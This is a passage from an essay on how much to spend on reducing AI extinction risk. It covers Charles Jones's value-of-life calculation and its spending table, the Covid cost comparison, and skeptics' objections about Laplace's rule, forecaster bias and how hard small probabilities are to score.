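In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates how much it would be worth paying to reduce such a risk. He starts from the value of about $10 million that US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

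How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In his main example, AI poses a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part, and further spending would achieve less and less. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

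Jones's calculation counts only people who are already alive. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the figure to 29.5 percent. The table shows how the answer changes with the risk. The rows for 0.38 and 3.8 percent come from putting those risks into his equation, and the others are his own results:

| Extinction risk over ten years | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
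|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.38% | about 5% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 3.8% | about 30% |

When the risk over ten years is below about 0.24 percent, even the first dollar of safety spending is worth less than what people would give up for it, so the best amount is zero. The result therefore depends heavily on when the risk falls. If the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is spread evenly up to 2100, only about 0.05 percent falls in any ten years, and optimal spending is zero. If the 3.8 percent from Laplace's rule is spread over a century, about 0.38 percent falls in the first ten years, which would justify spending roughly 5 percent of GDP.

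The weakest part of the model is the effect of spending, because nobody knows how much safety a trillion dollars would buy. Jones tried to allow for this by running 10 million simulations, with the risk varying between 0 and 2 percent and the effectiveness of spending varying widely. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations because the risk was very small or the money would have achieved too little. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that he could not give an exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1 percent of US GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

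The United States has accepted costs of this size before. Jones estimates that it lost about 4 percent of GDP responding to Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He argues only that people will give up a lot to avoid a small risk of death, not that this was the right amount.

Economists also count what people would gain from AI, which a limit on deaths leaves out. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large extinction risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live much longer. Growiec and Prettner ask how high a risk a well-meaning planner would accept in return for faster growth. A 3.8 percent risk could therefore be far above a regulator's limit and still be acceptable in some economic models, although their results depend heavily on the size of the benefits.

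### The skeptics' reply

A skeptic can accept this arithmetic and still reject the 3.8 percent figure, which comes from a prior and a list of 24 technologies. The same method would work on any other list of 24. For example, if we counted only 24 of the many musical instruments people have invented, Laplace's rule would give the next instrument a 3.8 percent chance of ending humanity, with 320 million expected deaths, yet nobody would spend 5 percent of GDP to prevent that.

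The expected deaths add no evidence about the risk, because they only multiply an uncertain probability by the world's population. The upper bound is determined by the small number of general-purpose technologies on record, and the true risk from a new one may be a thousandth of the bound or less.

However, people dismiss the risk from musical instruments, as they do the risk from wheels, because they know what these things do. They have no comparable understanding of highly advanced AI, so the example doesn't show that AI's risk is low.

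Skeptics also have reasons to distrust the published estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Shendruk objects that a figure like 10 percent sounds scientific although no data support it. Estimates can also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute found that people's median estimate of extinction risk from all causes fell by a factor of about 750,000 when they answered in odds instead of percentages.

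A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can be trusted on very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a probability below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. A forecaster who says 1 percent when the truth is one in a million could therefore still have an excellent track record.

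They conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers, especially when the restrictions burden some people more than others, as a ban on the open release of AI models would. Safety regulators, by contrast, usually require manufacturers to prove that their products are safe. Nobody can fly an airliner for billions of hours before approving it, so its manufacturer has to show from the design and from tests of its parts that a catastrophic failure is rare enough. If AI developers had to meet the same requirement, they could not do so with a short list of harmless technologies or a low forecast.
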